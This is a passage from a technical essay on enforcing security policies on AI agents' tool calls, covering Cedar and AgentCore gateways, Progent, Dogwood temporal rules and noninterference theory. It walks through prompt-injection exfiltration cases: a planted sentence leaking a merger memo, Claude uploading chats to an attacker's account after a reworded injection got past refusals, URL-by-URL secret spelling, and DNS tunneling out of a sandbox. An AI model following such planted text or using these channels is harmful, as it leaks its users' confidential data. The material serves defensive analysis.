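The gateway controls only the calls that pass through it, so a company that relies on it has to remove the agent's other routes out, including network access and stored passwords. If the legal assistant's computer stores the mail server's password, for example, a script on that computer can send the memo without calling `send_email`. AWS also describes placing the agent itself behind a gateway, so that nobody can start it by another route.

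The rules also don't cover the agent's replies, because a reply is not a tool call. That is harmless when the assistant answers Dana, who is allowed to read the memo, but it would matter for an assistant that talks to the public.

### Progent's rules for a single task

An approved list has to cover everything the team might ever need, so it is broader than any one task requires. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tried writing a new policy for each task. Like AgentCore's rules, each Progent rule allows or forbids a tool depending on the call's arguments, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. The model then normally receives an error with the reason for the block and a request to continue the user's task.

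A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before anyone outside the company can influence it. For Dana's request, the policy might let the assistant read the two documents, save a note, and email only the journalist. AgentCore's approved list would also let the assistant email the photographer.

Agents often discover partway through a task that they need something more, so the policy has to be able to change. After a tool call, the language model can propose a new policy based on the result, which an attacker may have written. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A change from P to P′ is a narrowing if

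A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that the new policy allows nothing that the old one did not. An SMT solver, the same kind of tool that compares Cedar policies, decides whether this holds. Progent applies a narrowing automatically and asks for approval of any other change. If the press kit fools the language model into adding an attacker's address, the solver will detect that the new policy allows more, and the change will wait for approval.

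Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on two benchmarks that plant malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office tasks, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without Progent.

In those runs, Progent automatically approved every change, so the solver's safeguard contributed nothing to the results. The first policy alone reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attacks succeeded, and only 6% of the changes needed approval. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from allowing only what the task needs. Three classifiers that look for injected text were also tested on AgentDojo and were ineffective, with many false alarms and many misses.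 Amazon's guardrails were not among them, but the result is a reason not to rely on guardrail conditions alone.

The benchmark figures provide little evidence about the press-kit attack, because Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that need only the permissions the user's task needs, and emailing the journalist is part of Dana's task. In their worked example, the rule for an outgoing Slack message fixes the recipient but accepts any text.

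Progent can run as a proxy between the agent and its tools. This requires no change to the agent, but the proxy, like a gateway, does not cover built-in tools. Developers can also build Progent into the agent's program, where it covers built-in tools too.

### Checking each step of a script

Many agents that maintain computer systems have one tool that runs scripts. At a gateway, reading a log file and deleting it are calls to the same tool with different text in one argument. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* presents an open-source system (Rex) that applies Cedar inside the script instead of at the gateway.

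The agent writes its script in Rhai, a small language with no built-in access to the computer. The script can reach files and services only through functions that Rex provides, and each function checks a Cedar policy before it acts. In AWS's demonstration, the policy allows a script to open and read files. A script that tries to write `/tmp/hello.txt` and read it back fails at the first step with a "permission denied" error. After the user adds the actions for creating and writing files to the policy, the same script completes.

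Rex checks what a script does to the machine, so the person responsible for the machine can set limits without knowing what scripts an agent will write. AWS's announcement gives no measurements of speed or resistance to attack. Rex protects only against scripts that run in it, so an agent with an ordinary shell on the same machine can bypass it.

### Writing the rules in plain English

Most companies already have their rules in English, and translating them by hand is slow. AgentCore can use a language model to draft Cedar from a description of the rules. The validator then checks the draft against the tools' schema, and the solver checks for rules that allow everything, allow nothing or contain impossible conditions. AWS reports that these checks make the drafts significantly more accurate but gives no figures.

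The checks find rules that cannot be right, but they miss reasonable-looking rules that don't match the requirement. For example, AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states a requirement that refunds be "limited to $500 or less" and implements it with the condition `context.input.amount < 500`. The rule is valid, but it denies a refund of exactly $500.

AutoCedar's reviewed targets narrow this gap but do not close it. Vatsa and colleagues examined the 22 of 200 cases in which AutoCedar did not match the reference policy. Three runs did not finish. The other 19 produced policies that passed every check against their targets, so the targets were wrong. In 17 of those 19, the target allowed too much access by requiring the policy to permit requests that the reference denied.

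AutoCedar outperformed a model that writes the rules directly by a wider margin on requirements from real documents, where the model also had to write the schema. AutoCedar's policies correctly decided 268 of 270 requests, while the directly written policies correctly decided 109 of 253. The totals differ because each schema could express only some of the 316 test requests. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet tested AutoCedar with human reviewers approving the targets.

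*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) translates a larger document into Cedar, an 88-rule safety policy for agents that work with medical records. An earlier team had written the policy and programmed checks for 23 of the rules by hand. One model drafted Cedar rules from the whole policy and another judged whether the drafts matched the text, while Cedar's tools checked for syntax errors and contradictions. A model also copied extra restrictions from the earlier team's code. Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded agent runs to see which ones the Cedar rules would have blocked.

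The Cedar rules blocked 42 of 49 adversarial runs and 167 of 300 ordinary ones in which the hand-written checks had left no violations of their 23 rules. Mondl and colleagues attribute this to the broader coverage of the 88 Cedar rules, but those rules could equally be too strict, since the test did not measure whether agents could still do their work. Of the 86 ordinary runs that tried to change a record, the Cedar rules blocked 85. The two rules that blocked most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before any change. A recorded run with nobody present to confirm would probably fail them whatever the agent did, and a policy that forbade all changes would have scored slightly better. Mondl and colleagues warn that overly strict rules lead developers to switch protection off.

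Some errors come from ambiguity in the English rule. In its guidance on writing rules for translation, AWS notes that "no more than three transfers per hour" does not specify whether the limit applies to each caller or to each account. A translator has to pick one, and both versions are valid. AWS therefore returns each generated rule next to the sentence it came from, and the owner decides whether they match.

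AWS's service sets aside sentences that it cannot turn into a condition on a call. "Keep the merger confidential" would probably be one of them, because no claim or argument records whether an email reveals the merger. The team could replace it with "email only approved addresses", which is easy to translate but would allow the email containing the memo.

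## Why permitted calls can still leak information

The legal team's four Cedar rules allow every call in the press-kit attack, in which a planted sentence makes the assistant add the merger memo to the journalist's email. The engine evaluates four requests:

| Call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `read_document` on the merger memo | allow | The assistant is cleared for confidential documents |
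| `save_note` with the summary | allow | The team's agents may write to the team's notebook |
| `read_document` on the press kit | allow | The press kit is in the merger folder and not confidential |
| `send_email` to the journalist, with the press kit and the memo | allow | The address is approved and verified |

Each decision is correct under the rules, yet the memo leaves the company.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes such leaks as a confused-deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Neither the agency that planted the sentence nor the journalist is allowed to read the memo, but the assistant is allowed to read it and to write to the journalist. Muruaga argues that a model better at resisting injection would not remove the problem, because the permissions that make the leak possible would remain.

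### Every combination of permitted requests passes

Fix the rules and the data they refer to, and let P be the set of requests that the engine allows. A run of the assistant produces a sequence of requests r₁, r₂, …, rₙ. A per-request policy lets the whole run through exactly when

r₁ ∈ P and r₂ ∈ P and … and rₙ ∈ P.

This condition does not depend on the order of the requests or on how many times each one occurs. If the engine allows a run, it also allows the same requests in any other order and with any number of repetitions. If it allows two runs, it allows any mixture of their requests. A cap on each refund therefore does not limit the total.

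If the team wants to ban emailing outsiders after reading the memo, its rule has to accept "email, then read" and reject "read, then email". Both runs contain the same two requests, so a per-request policy accepts both or rejects both. The team can stop the second run only by removing the read or the email from P, which also stops the first run.

Better rules of the same kind, or more thorough proofs about them, do not prevent the leak. Cedar's solver can establish exactly which requests a policy permits, but the leak consists entirely of requests the policy should permit. Denning's flow rules avoid this weakness because under them a sequence of secure steps is itself secure.

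### Noninterference

To say exactly what the policy fails to guarantee, the team needs a definition of a leak that covers copying, paraphrase and subtler signals. The usual one is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in 1982. In their version, removing every command issued by high-clearance users must not change what low-clearance users observe.

For the assistant, let m be the text of the memo and let x be everything else that goes into a run, including Dana's request, the press kit and the address list. Let out(m, x) be the emails that leave the company. The assistant satisfies noninterference if, for every x and every pair of memos m and m′,

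out(m, x) = out(m′, x).

One way to test for a leak is to replace the merger memo with one about a different deal and run the assistant again with nothing else changed. The assistant passes if the journalist receives exactly the same email. The note to the team may differ, because outsiders cannot read it. A faithful assistant passes because the press kit does not depend on the memo. An assistant fails if it pastes in the memo, paraphrases it, or changes even one word of the email because of it.

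A language model chooses its words partly at random, so two runs can differ even with the same memo. The comparison therefore has to hold the random choices fixed or compare how probable each email is. Comparing only which emails are possible would miss some leaks. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing among the three at random. Both 0 and 1 are possible outputs whatever the secret is, but if the three choices are equally likely, the output matches the secret two times out of three.

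### Why no test on single runs is exact

Suppose the memo records either that the merger will go ahead or that the parties have called it off. Three assistants send the journalist the same press kit and differ only in how they open the email:

| Assistant | Merger going ahead | Merger called off |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Dear" | "Dear" |
| B | "Hello" | "Hello" |
| C | "Dear" | "Hello" |

A and B reveal nothing, but C reveals to anyone who knows the code whether the merger is going ahead. C's run in the first column is identical to A's, and its run in the second is identical to B's. So a test that examines one run at a time and accepts every run of A and B must also accept every run of C. Noninterference is a property of the assistant as a whole and cannot be defined by a set of acceptable runs.

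Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) turned this observation into a limit on every mechanism that watches the steps of a running system and stops it when the next step would break a policy. Firewalls, operating-system access checks and gateways running Cedar all work this way.

Such a monitor has access only to what has already happened in the current run. A policy it can enforce must therefore be checkable on each run separately. Later steps cannot undo a violation, because the monitor has to decide immediately, and every violation must be detectable after a finite number of steps. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only policies that meet these conditions, which are called safety properties.

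Access control is a safety property because a violation is an unauthorised operation, which the monitor can refuse. A guarantee that nobody waits forever for a resource is not a safety property, because any wait might still end, but adding a maximum waiting time makes it one. Noninterference fails the first requirement for a safety property, which is that each run can be judged separately.

This limit applies beyond per-request policies. A gateway that kept a perfect record of every call in the session could distinguish "read, then email" from "email, then read", but it still could not distinguish assistant C from assistant A from one run.

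Clarkson and Schneider later developed a general theory of policies like noninterference. In it, a run is a trace, an ordinary policy is a set of acceptable traces, and a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, each represented by all of its traces. One strict form of noninterference requires that if two runs start out looking the same to an outsider, they keep looking the same. A pair of finite runs is enough to show a violation, so this policy resembles a safety property, which a single finite run can violate.

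That resemblance makes the property checkable by other means. Clarkson and Schneider proved that a policy that k runs can refute becomes a safety property of a system that runs k copies side by side. A verifier can therefore join two copies of a program, give them the same public inputs and different secrets, and prove that their public outputs always agree. A company could try something similar by running its assistant twice, once with the real memo and once with a dummy, and comparing the emails before sending either. This would catch the press-kit attack if the model's random choices were held fixed. But it doubles the computation, and matching emails for one pair of memos don't prove that the emails would match for every pair.

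Schneider's limit does not apply to compilers and theorem provers, because they analyse a program's text before it runs and can reason about all its possible runs at once.

### Enforcing a stricter rule

Schneider's result shows that a monitor cannot enforce noninterference exactly. As he points out in a footnote, it can still enforce a stricter policy that implies noninterference. If every run that satisfies policy Q is free of leaks, enforcing Q prevents leaks, although it also rejects some harmless runs.

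One example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor has two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in the first, moves to the second when the program first reads a file, and from then on refuses every send.

Under this rule, the assistant could not email outsiders after opening the memo. Emails it sent earlier cannot depend on the memo's text, because the model had not yet seen it. Outsiders therefore receive the same emails whatever the memo contains, provided the memo has no other way into the model's prompt, such as a summary left over from an earlier session.

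This rule also blocks harmless runs, such as one where the assistant reads the memo and then tries to send a clean press kit. Schneider notes the extreme case, in which a policy that forbids every run enforces any safety property. Finding a rule strict enough to prevent the leak is much easier than finding one that also lets the assistant do its job.

Later work gave monitors more powers without changing the basic limit. Hublet, Basin and Krstić, in *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, study enforcers that can suppress some actions, cause others, and only observe the rest. They prove that such an enforcer can enforce only safety properties, though not all of them. In their example, a system that controls a set of doors can keep a door closed but cannot stop people knocking, so it cannot enforce a rule against knocking. Similarly, a gateway cannot enforce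 a rule against actions that do not pass through it.

### Checking the body of the email

Inspecting what the assistant sends would not catch every leak. Pattern matching, such as Cedar's `like` operator, misses paraphrases, translations, and encodings that replace each letter with another. A classifier that compares meanings would catch more paraphrases, but it could not detect the leak in assistant C's emails from their text, because "Dear" is an ordinary way to begin a letter.

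An attacker can also split a secret so that no single message contains much of it. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that fetch web addresses automatically and read planted instructions in the previews. Splitting the secret across several requests reduced the leakage measured in any single request by 73% and got past simple data-loss checks, which evaluated each request alone, as a per-request policy does.

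A filter can create a leak. Suppose it blocks any email that mentions the buyer named in the memo. The planted text gets the assistant to send the journalist four emails, each mentioning a different likely buyer. Three arrive, and the missing one identifies the buyer, even if the model never read the memo.

Blocking more runs of a system never breaks a safety property, so administrators can normally add restrictions without introducing violations. Clarkson and Schneider show that some forms of noninterference are not safety properties, so blocking runs can create a leak. For example, a system that can output 0, 1 or the secret bit reveals nothing through its set of possible outputs. But if a restriction blocks every run except those that output the secret bit, the system always reveals it.

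### Restricting the destination

A list of approved destinations works better than a content filter because it does not depend on recognising the secret. However, it prevents leaks only if nobody hostile can read what arrives at those destinations. If the legal team approves a shared press inbox that an outside agency also uses, the agency can read a confidential memo sent there.

Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, a security researcher's post from October 2025, describes an attack on Anthropic's Claude that worked through a shared destination. By default, Claude's tool for running code could reach only a short list of domains, mostly for installing software packages. The list included the domain of Anthropic's own API, through which customers can upload files to their Anthropic accounts with the Files API.

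In the demonstration, a user asked Claude to summarise a document containing planted text. The text led Claude to save the user's most recent chat to a file and upload it to the attacker's Anthropic account, using the attacker's key. The upload went to a permitted domain. According to the documentation, one upload could carry 30 MB. Claude refused some versions of the planted text as suspicious, but a reworded version worked.

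The researcher reported the attack on October 25, 2025. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, calling it a model safety issue. On October 30, it confirmed that such vulnerabilities are in scope and that closing the report was a process error. Anthropic's documentation already warned that Claude could be tricked into sending data to third parties, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly.

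The same route also appeared in other Anthropic products. The developer Simon Willison (2026) reported in January that the company PromptArmor had used it to take files out of Claude Cowork, which also limited outgoing traffic to a list of domains that included Anthropic's. Oasis Security's *Claude.ai Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration* describes an attack on ordinary Claude sessions that combined the Files API with two other weaknesses.

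As a fix, the researcher proposed that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. A list of domains can't express that because it doesn't record accounts. A per-request rule can, much as AgentCore can compare a customer number in a call with the one in the user's token. But the rule's author has to realise that the account matters, and the check needs access to information about which account a key belongs to.

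OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so a link that begins on a trusted domain can end on an attacker's. The request itself can also leak information, because the website receives the full address the agent requests, and an attacker can persuade a model to put private data in that address.

### Fixing every argument

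The team could also fix every argument, so that the assistant can only choose from a list of complete calls. Suppose a policy lets it fetch any of 64 specific web pages and nothing else. The attacker can read the server's log, and the planted text assigns a number to each page.

Each fetch is a choice among 64 = 2⁶ possibilities, so it can convey 6 bits. In general, if the attacker can tell n permitted calls apart, k calls made in order can convey

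k × log₂ n bits.

Sending out a 128-bit encryption key at 6 bits per fetch takes 22 fetches (128 / 6 ≈ 21.3). The policy approves all of them because each page is on the list. A per-request policy doesn't limit the number of fetches, so with enough of them the assistant can send out a document of any length.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a real attack of this kind on ChatGPT. ChatGPT would open addresses only exactly as provided, so the attacker supplied 37 complete addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for the space. ChatGPT then spelled out the secret by opening the address for each character in turn, which leaked about 5.2 bits per request.

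OpenAI lets agents automatically open only addresses that its crawler has already found on the public web. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so an address it has recorded is unlikely to contain a particular user's data. If the crawler has not recorded an address, the agent either looks for another source or asks the user to approve the link. OpenAI says the aim is only to prevent quiet leaks through the address itself.

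An attacker who controls a website can still get its pages indexed and use them to leak data. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a moderately large blog probably already has 36 indexed pages, one for each letter and digit, and an attacker could use thousands. With 4,096 pages, each fetch would convey 12 bits, so 11 fetches would leak the 128-bit key. OpenAI's paper acknowledges the weakness. Anthropic similarly limits Claude's web-fetching tool to exact addresses that the user entered or that its search tool returned. Willison (2026) reported in July that Ayush Paul had found a hole in that design too.

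Embrace The Red suggests stopping an agent from opening the same address twice in a session. This would defeat an attack that spells words with one page per letter, since most words repeat letters. It does less against an attacker who encodes data in the order of the pages. With 64 pages and no repeats, 23 fetches are enough for the 128-bit key, one more than before. If the requests reach the server out of order, a practical difficulty for attackers according to the post, only the set of pages opened carries information, which is at most 64 bits. A limit on repeats also requires a record of earlier calls, so a per-request policy cannot impose it.

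Leaking information this way is slow compared with pasting a document into an email, and a model that miscounts will garble the message. But passwords, keys and yes-or-no facts are short, and a secret can leak over many sessions. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that splits a secret into k shares and must never output all of them across all its runs. The record of a single session is not enough to tell whether it has done so.

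### Closing the network

A company might instead run the agent's code in a sandbox with no network access, which works if the sandbox blocks every route out. BeyondTrust (2026), a security company, found at least one route out of Code Interpreter, the tool in Amazon's AgentCore that runs code an agent writes. AWS had originally described the tool's Sandbox mode as isolated, with no external access.

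Sandbox mode blocked ordinary connections but allowed queries to the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates domain names into numerical addresses. A query for an unfamiliar name eventually reaches a server chosen by the domain's owner. Code in the sandbox could therefore send data to the owner by including it in the name it looked up, and the owner could send commands back in the replies. BeyondTrust demonstrated this by extracting customer records, test credentials and financial data from storage that the sandbox had permission to read.

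An attacker first needs to get code into the sandbox. The tool is designed to run code, and text planted in a spreadsheet can influence the code that a model writes to analyse it. BeyondTrust also found that the default role in AWS's starter kit let the sandbox read all of the customer's storage and stored secrets, far more than an analysis task needs. A Cedar rule at the gateway would have evaluated only one call to run code, and permitted it.

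BeyondTrust reported the problem on September 1, 2025. AWS reproduced it, deployed a fix on November 1 and later rolled it back. In December it decided to change the documentation instead of fixing the behaviour. It said publicly that the service was operating as expected, because the sandbox needs DNS to reach Amazon's S3 storage. It recommended a different network mode to customers who want complete isolation. BeyondTrust published its findings on March 16, 2026, and AWS closed the channel on April 15. AWS's *Resource management* page now describes Sandbox mode as providing "limited external network access to AWS services".

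AWS had not listed DNS as a way to send data, so no rule about sending applied to it. Programs can also signal through the timing of their actions, which is even harder to prevent.

### Removing the read or the send

A per-request policy can prevent the leak by stopping the assistant from reading the memo or from sending anything outside the company by any route. But Dana's task requires both reading the memo and sending something outside, so under either restriction the assistant can do only half of it.

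Muruaga proposes a compromise that leaves both permissions in place but forbids combining them within one session. The system keeps a list of prohibited pairs of action types, such as reading confidential data and sending to outsiders, and checks each new call against the calls already made. It also checks whether the call fits the task the user declared at the start. Muruaga proves that no permitted session can produce a prohibited combination, as long as the list is complete and the system handles calls one at a time.

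To test the system regardless of whether an attack could fool the model, Muruaga inserted the attacker's call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. On AgentDojo, the benchmark that Progent also used, the system cut the success rate of data thefts from 75–100%, depending on the kind of task, to 0%. It also blocked all 544 data-stealing cases from another benchmark, InjecAgent. The share of legitimate tasks that agents completed fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other.

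Some of that loss is probably unavoidable with this approach, because a ban on a combination of actions blocks legitimate tasks that need both, as well as leaks. The loss also depends on how finely the company sorts its tools. If `read_document` counts as a single type of action, the assistant cannot send the email after reading even the press kit. If reading confidential documents is a separate type, the assistant can email the press kit as long as it has not opened the memo.

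Dana's request can be split between two sessions. One could read the memo and write the note, and another, which never sees the memo, could read the press kit and send the email. The team would have to keep the second session from reading the notes, or the summary could reach the journalist through them. Under Muruaga's threat model, attackers cannot operate across sessions. Splitting fails when the outgoing message has to use the secret, as in a reply to the other company's lawyers about the terms of the merger.

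### Putting the history into Cedar's data

The argument about combinations assumed that the data stay fixed while the assistant works. Cedar's defenders can fairly object that they need not. The program that calls Cedar can remember that the assistant has opened a confidential document and supply that fact with each later request. The legal team would declare the fact in its schema and add a rule:

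```
action send_email appliesTo {
  principal: [Agent],
  resource: [Address],
  context: { read_confidential: Bool }
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"send_email",
  resource
) when { context.read_confidential };
```

The gateway sets `read_confidential` to false when a session starts and to true when the assistant opens the memo. Cedar can therefore allow the email before the assistant reads the memo and deny it afterwards, which no rule over fixed data could do. On AgentCore, an interceptor could provide the same flag by storing it between calls and adding it to the arguments, overwriting any value the model had written there.

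This divides Schneider's two-state monitor between two programs. In his notation, each rule of a monitor has a guard, which tests the current state and the next action, and a command, which updates the state. Cedar evaluates the guard, and the gateway runs the command. Engines that decide each request independently can therefore help enforce rules about history. Cedar cannot stop an email after a read by itself, but it can together with the gateway.

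Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, rejects the arrangement as "a correctness and performance pathology, not a solution." That seems too strong. Supplying one true-or-false value takes almost no computation, and Tallam's own design keeps an existing policy language for decisions on individual requests and adds logic around it to track the session. The correctness concern is valid, though, because the guarantee now depends on code outside Cedar.

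That code must record the read before the memo's text reaches the model, or an email could get through first. It must include `read_confidential` in every request, because Cedar skips the rule and allows the email if the value is missing. It must also recognise the memo in every form, including a colleague's note that quotes it, another agent's summary, or a condensed version of an earlier conversation. And it must not reset `read_confidential` while any of that text is still in the prompt.

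Even when the gateway computes the value correctly, the value describes the session and not the email, so the rule cannot distinguish a clean press kit from one with the memo attached. For the rule to distinguish them, the gateway would need to identify which documents influenced the text of the email body.

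## Policies that remember earlier calls

The legal team's own code has to record each read and pass the value of the `read_confidential` flag to Cedar. Dogwood, the extension of Cedar that AgentCore uses for guardrail conditions, keeps this record in the policy engine, so a rule can refer to earlier calls directly. AWS released Dogwood as open source in August 2026.

### The event history and the temporal clause

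AgentCore's policy engine keeps a history of events for each session. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* defines three kinds:

| Event | When the engine records it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| `request` | The engine authorises a call | The call's arguments |
| `response` | The tool returns successfully | The arguments and the fields of the result |
| `error` | The engine denies the call, or the tool fails | The arguments |

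A rule that uses the history has a `when temporal` clause. The team wants to ban outside email for 24 hours after the assistant reads a confidential document:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"LegalTools___send_email",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway ARN>"
) when temporal {
  formerly within 24h
    AgentCore::Action::"LegalTools___read_document"::request{
      eventResource: resource,
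      input.confidential: true
    }
};
```

The `confidential` argument comes from the interceptor described earlier. The rule matches the `request` event because the engine records it when it authorises the read, before the memo's text reaches the model. Matching the `response` event instead would leave a short gap in which an email could get through.

Cedar still makes the final decision. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, Dogwood translates each temporal condition into a context field, and its interpreter fills in that field from the history before Cedar runs. With a made-up field name, Cedar evaluates roughly this:

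```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"LegalTools___send_email",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway ARN>"
) when { context.confidential_read_in_last_24h };
```

This is the team's earlier flag again, except that AWS now maintains it.

### The operators

Dogwood takes its operators from metric first-order temporal logic, and Hublet and colleagues study policies written in the same logic. Its formulas can refer to other moments (temporal), measure the time between them (metric), and use variables for values such as amounts (first-order).

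Let the events in a session happen at times t₁ ≤ t₂ ≤ … and let event i be the call awaiting a decision. Then `formerly within w A` is true if

there is some j ≤ i with tᵢ − tⱼ ≤ w and event j matches A.

The operator `B since within w A` also requires B to hold at every event after j, up to and including i. AWS uses it for single-use approvals. A transfer goes through if an approval came back within the last hour and no transfer has completed since.

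The other two operators, `count` and `sum`, work on the matching events in a window. They let a policy limit the total refunded, whereas the earlier $500 cap allowed ten refunds of $450 each. If a rule forbids refunds once the session's total exceeds $1,000, the engine allows the first two, which total $900, and denies the third. The total includes the refund under review because the engine adds the current request to the history before evaluating the rule.

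Rules can also match `error` events. One of AWS's example rules forbids transfers for three minutes after the engine denies a balance lookup. The legal team could close the merger folder after a denied email, since trying to email an unknown address may be a sign of planted text. But a mail-server failure also produces an `error` event, so an outage would close the folder too.

These conditions concern only the past and the present, so the engine can decide each call immediately. AWS plans to add rules about what must eventually happen. Blocking calls is not enough to enforce those rules, because refusing an agent's calls cannot make it, for example, file a report.

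### The merger memo in both orders

Dana's request does not specify whether the assistant should write the note or send the email first. The outcome depends on which it chooses:

| Step | Memo first | Press kit first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the memo: allow | Read the press kit: allow |
| 2 | Save the summary: allow | Email the journalist: allow |
| 3 | Read the press kit: allow | Read the memo: allow |
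| 4 | Email the journalist: **deny** | Save the summary: allow |

The rule stops the press-kit attack whichever document the assistant reads first. If it has already read the memo, the engine denies the email. If it reads the press kit first and follows the planted sentence, it has to open the memo to get the text, and the engine then denies the email.

If the assistant reads the memo first, the engine also denies an email containing only the press kit, because with the history, as with the team's flag, everything the assistant sends after that read counts as secret.

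The team could tell the assistant in its prompt to send outside email before opening confidential files. The assistant may ignore that instruction, but the rule would still block the email, so the only result would be an unfinished task. Enforcing the order with another rule would be worse, because if the engine permitted the memo only after an email had gone out, nobody could open it on a day with no email to send.

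The ban can also end too early, because AgentCore limits a time window to 24 hours. If Dana returns to the same conversation two days later, the memo may still be in the prompt, but the read is too old to match, so the engine allows the email.

### Requiring an argument to equal an earlier result

Temporal rules can compare an argument in the current call with a value that an earlier tool returned. AWS's example permits a transfer only if the destination account matches one that a balance lookup returned within the last hour. The rule requires an earlier `response` event from the lookup tool that satisfies the constraint `output.accountId: context.input.toAccount`.

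If the model invents an account number, or copies one from a planted sentence, the engine denies the transfer because no lookup returned that number. This is a strong check on exactly copied values and needs no classifier.

The rule doesn't ensure that the account is the right one, though. An attacker who is also a customer of the bank could plant text that makes the agent look up the attacker's account first, and the transfer would then match. A transfer to the account on the fraudulent invoice mentioned earlier would also pass if the rule accepted account numbers from a tool that reads invoices.

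For the legal team, the value to check is the email's body. A rule that forbids a body equal to the memo's text would be nearly useless, since changing one word defeats it. The reverse works better. The team could let an email through after the memo only if its body is identical to the text that an earlier read of a public document returned:

```
formerly within 1h
  AgentCore::Action::"LegalTools___read_document"::response{
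    eventResource: resource,
    input.confidential: false,
    output.text: context.input.body
  }
```

With this exception, the assistant could send the clean press kit in either order and could not add the memo. But it also could not greet the journalist by name, shorten the press kit or answer a question about it. This is close to Lampson's masking, in which somebody fixes the contents of the legitimate channel in advance. If the assistant may write its own words, an equality test cannot distinguish harmless rewording from a reworded secret.

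### Calls that overlap

Agents often issue several calls at once, which can break a rule that works for calls made one at a time. InfoQ reports an AWS example in which an agent with a $5,000 cap sends three $2,000 transfers before any has finished.

| Transfer | Total if the rule adds up responses | Decision | Total if the rule adds up requests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0 | allow | $2,000 | allow |
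| Second | $0 | allow | $4,000 | allow |
| Third | $0 | allow | $6,000 | deny |

A transfer has no `response` event until it completes, so the first rule lets $6,000 through. The second rule differs by one word and adds up requests instead. It has a smaller drawback, since a transfer the engine authorised still counts towards the cap if the tool then fails.

If a `permit` depends on an earlier response, a delay in that response only makes the engine deny a call it should have allowed. A delay is dangerous when the response would have taken permission away. AWS's one-use approval has this weakness because it checks that no transfer has *completed* since the approval, so two transfers sent together would probably both pass on one approval. AWS's *Temporal policies* advises developers to wait for each response before making a call that depends on it. That is reasonable for an honest program,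 but an agent following planted text has no reason to wait.

### Where the history starts and stops

Each history belongs to one session, and the calling program chooses the session's ID and sends it with every request. If an engine has temporal rules, a request without an ID fails. A caller can start an empty history by changing the ID, so AWS says that a call limit of this kind "is not a security control against a determined caller."

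How much this matters depends on who can change the ID. In an ordinary agent loop, the surrounding program sets the ID and the model cannot change it. A coding agent that can run its own scripts with the gateway's credentials might be able to change it. The ID should therefore come from code that the agent cannot edit or imitate.

An administrator can also reset the history by accident. Adding or changing a temporal rule ends the engine's open sessions, and the next request in each one fails. AWS instructs callers to start a new session and resend the request. If the assistant has already read the memo and its program follows these instructions, the engine will allow the email because the new history is empty, even though the memo is still in the prompt. A program that starts a new session should also clear the prompt.

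Even without a reset, a secret can pass from one session to another through storage, which was also the risk in splitting Dana's task in two. If the assistant saves its summary to the notes in the morning and opens them in an afternoon session, it can email the summary to the journalist, because the afternoon session contains no confidential read. Forbidding the assistant to save notes after a confidential read would prevent this, but it would also block half of Dana's task. A Dogwood rule can't mark the note as confidential instead, because it can only allow or deny a call.

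AgentCore limits each engine to 25 temporal policies and each policy to three temporal operators. The team's email rule uses one operator and its press-kit exception would use another, so these limits are unlikely to affect a small team. A bank with separate rules for dozens of tools would reach them. The gateway and its targets must also be in one AWS account and region, and any outside component between them must pass on the token that links an agent's calls.

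### A history for the agent's own computer

AgentCore's history includes only calls that pass through the gateway, so it omits a script that reads a file on the agent's own machine. The August release included an interpreter that developers could run themselves, but AWS intended it for testing, not production. InfoQ lists what a company would have to add, including trusted timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage and strict separation between customers.

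AWS has since released the Dogwood Local Engine, which applies temporal rules to an agent's actions on the machine where it runs. In October 2026, AWS added Strands Box, a sandbox built on that engine. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes checkpoints for shell commands, Python code, MCP tools and network traffic, and all four write to one history. A rule can block outgoing web requests after the agent has read a folder of customer data, whether it read the folder with a shell command or a Python script.

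The sandbox also replaces configured API keys with placeholders, and the network checkpoint swaps the real keys back in as requests leave. The placeholders would have protected any configured keys in the incident described earlier, where a coding assistant collected its environment variables and leaked live passwords.

When a user grants a Strands Box agent direct access to a file, the operating system enforces that access and the read never enters the history. The email rule therefore does not protect the memo if the user stores it in a directly granted folder. Strands Box is a developer preview for Macs with Apple chips. AWS's Marc Brooker acknowledges that it relies on more trusted code than simpler sandboxes, so a bug could let an agent bypass the policy.

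### Losing Cedar's proofs

Cedar's analysis tools do not support temporal conditions. According to InfoQ, this is why AWS built a separate language instead of extending Cedar. The tools can still prove properties of plain Cedar rules, but they cannot prove that an edited temporal rule allows the same runs as the old one.

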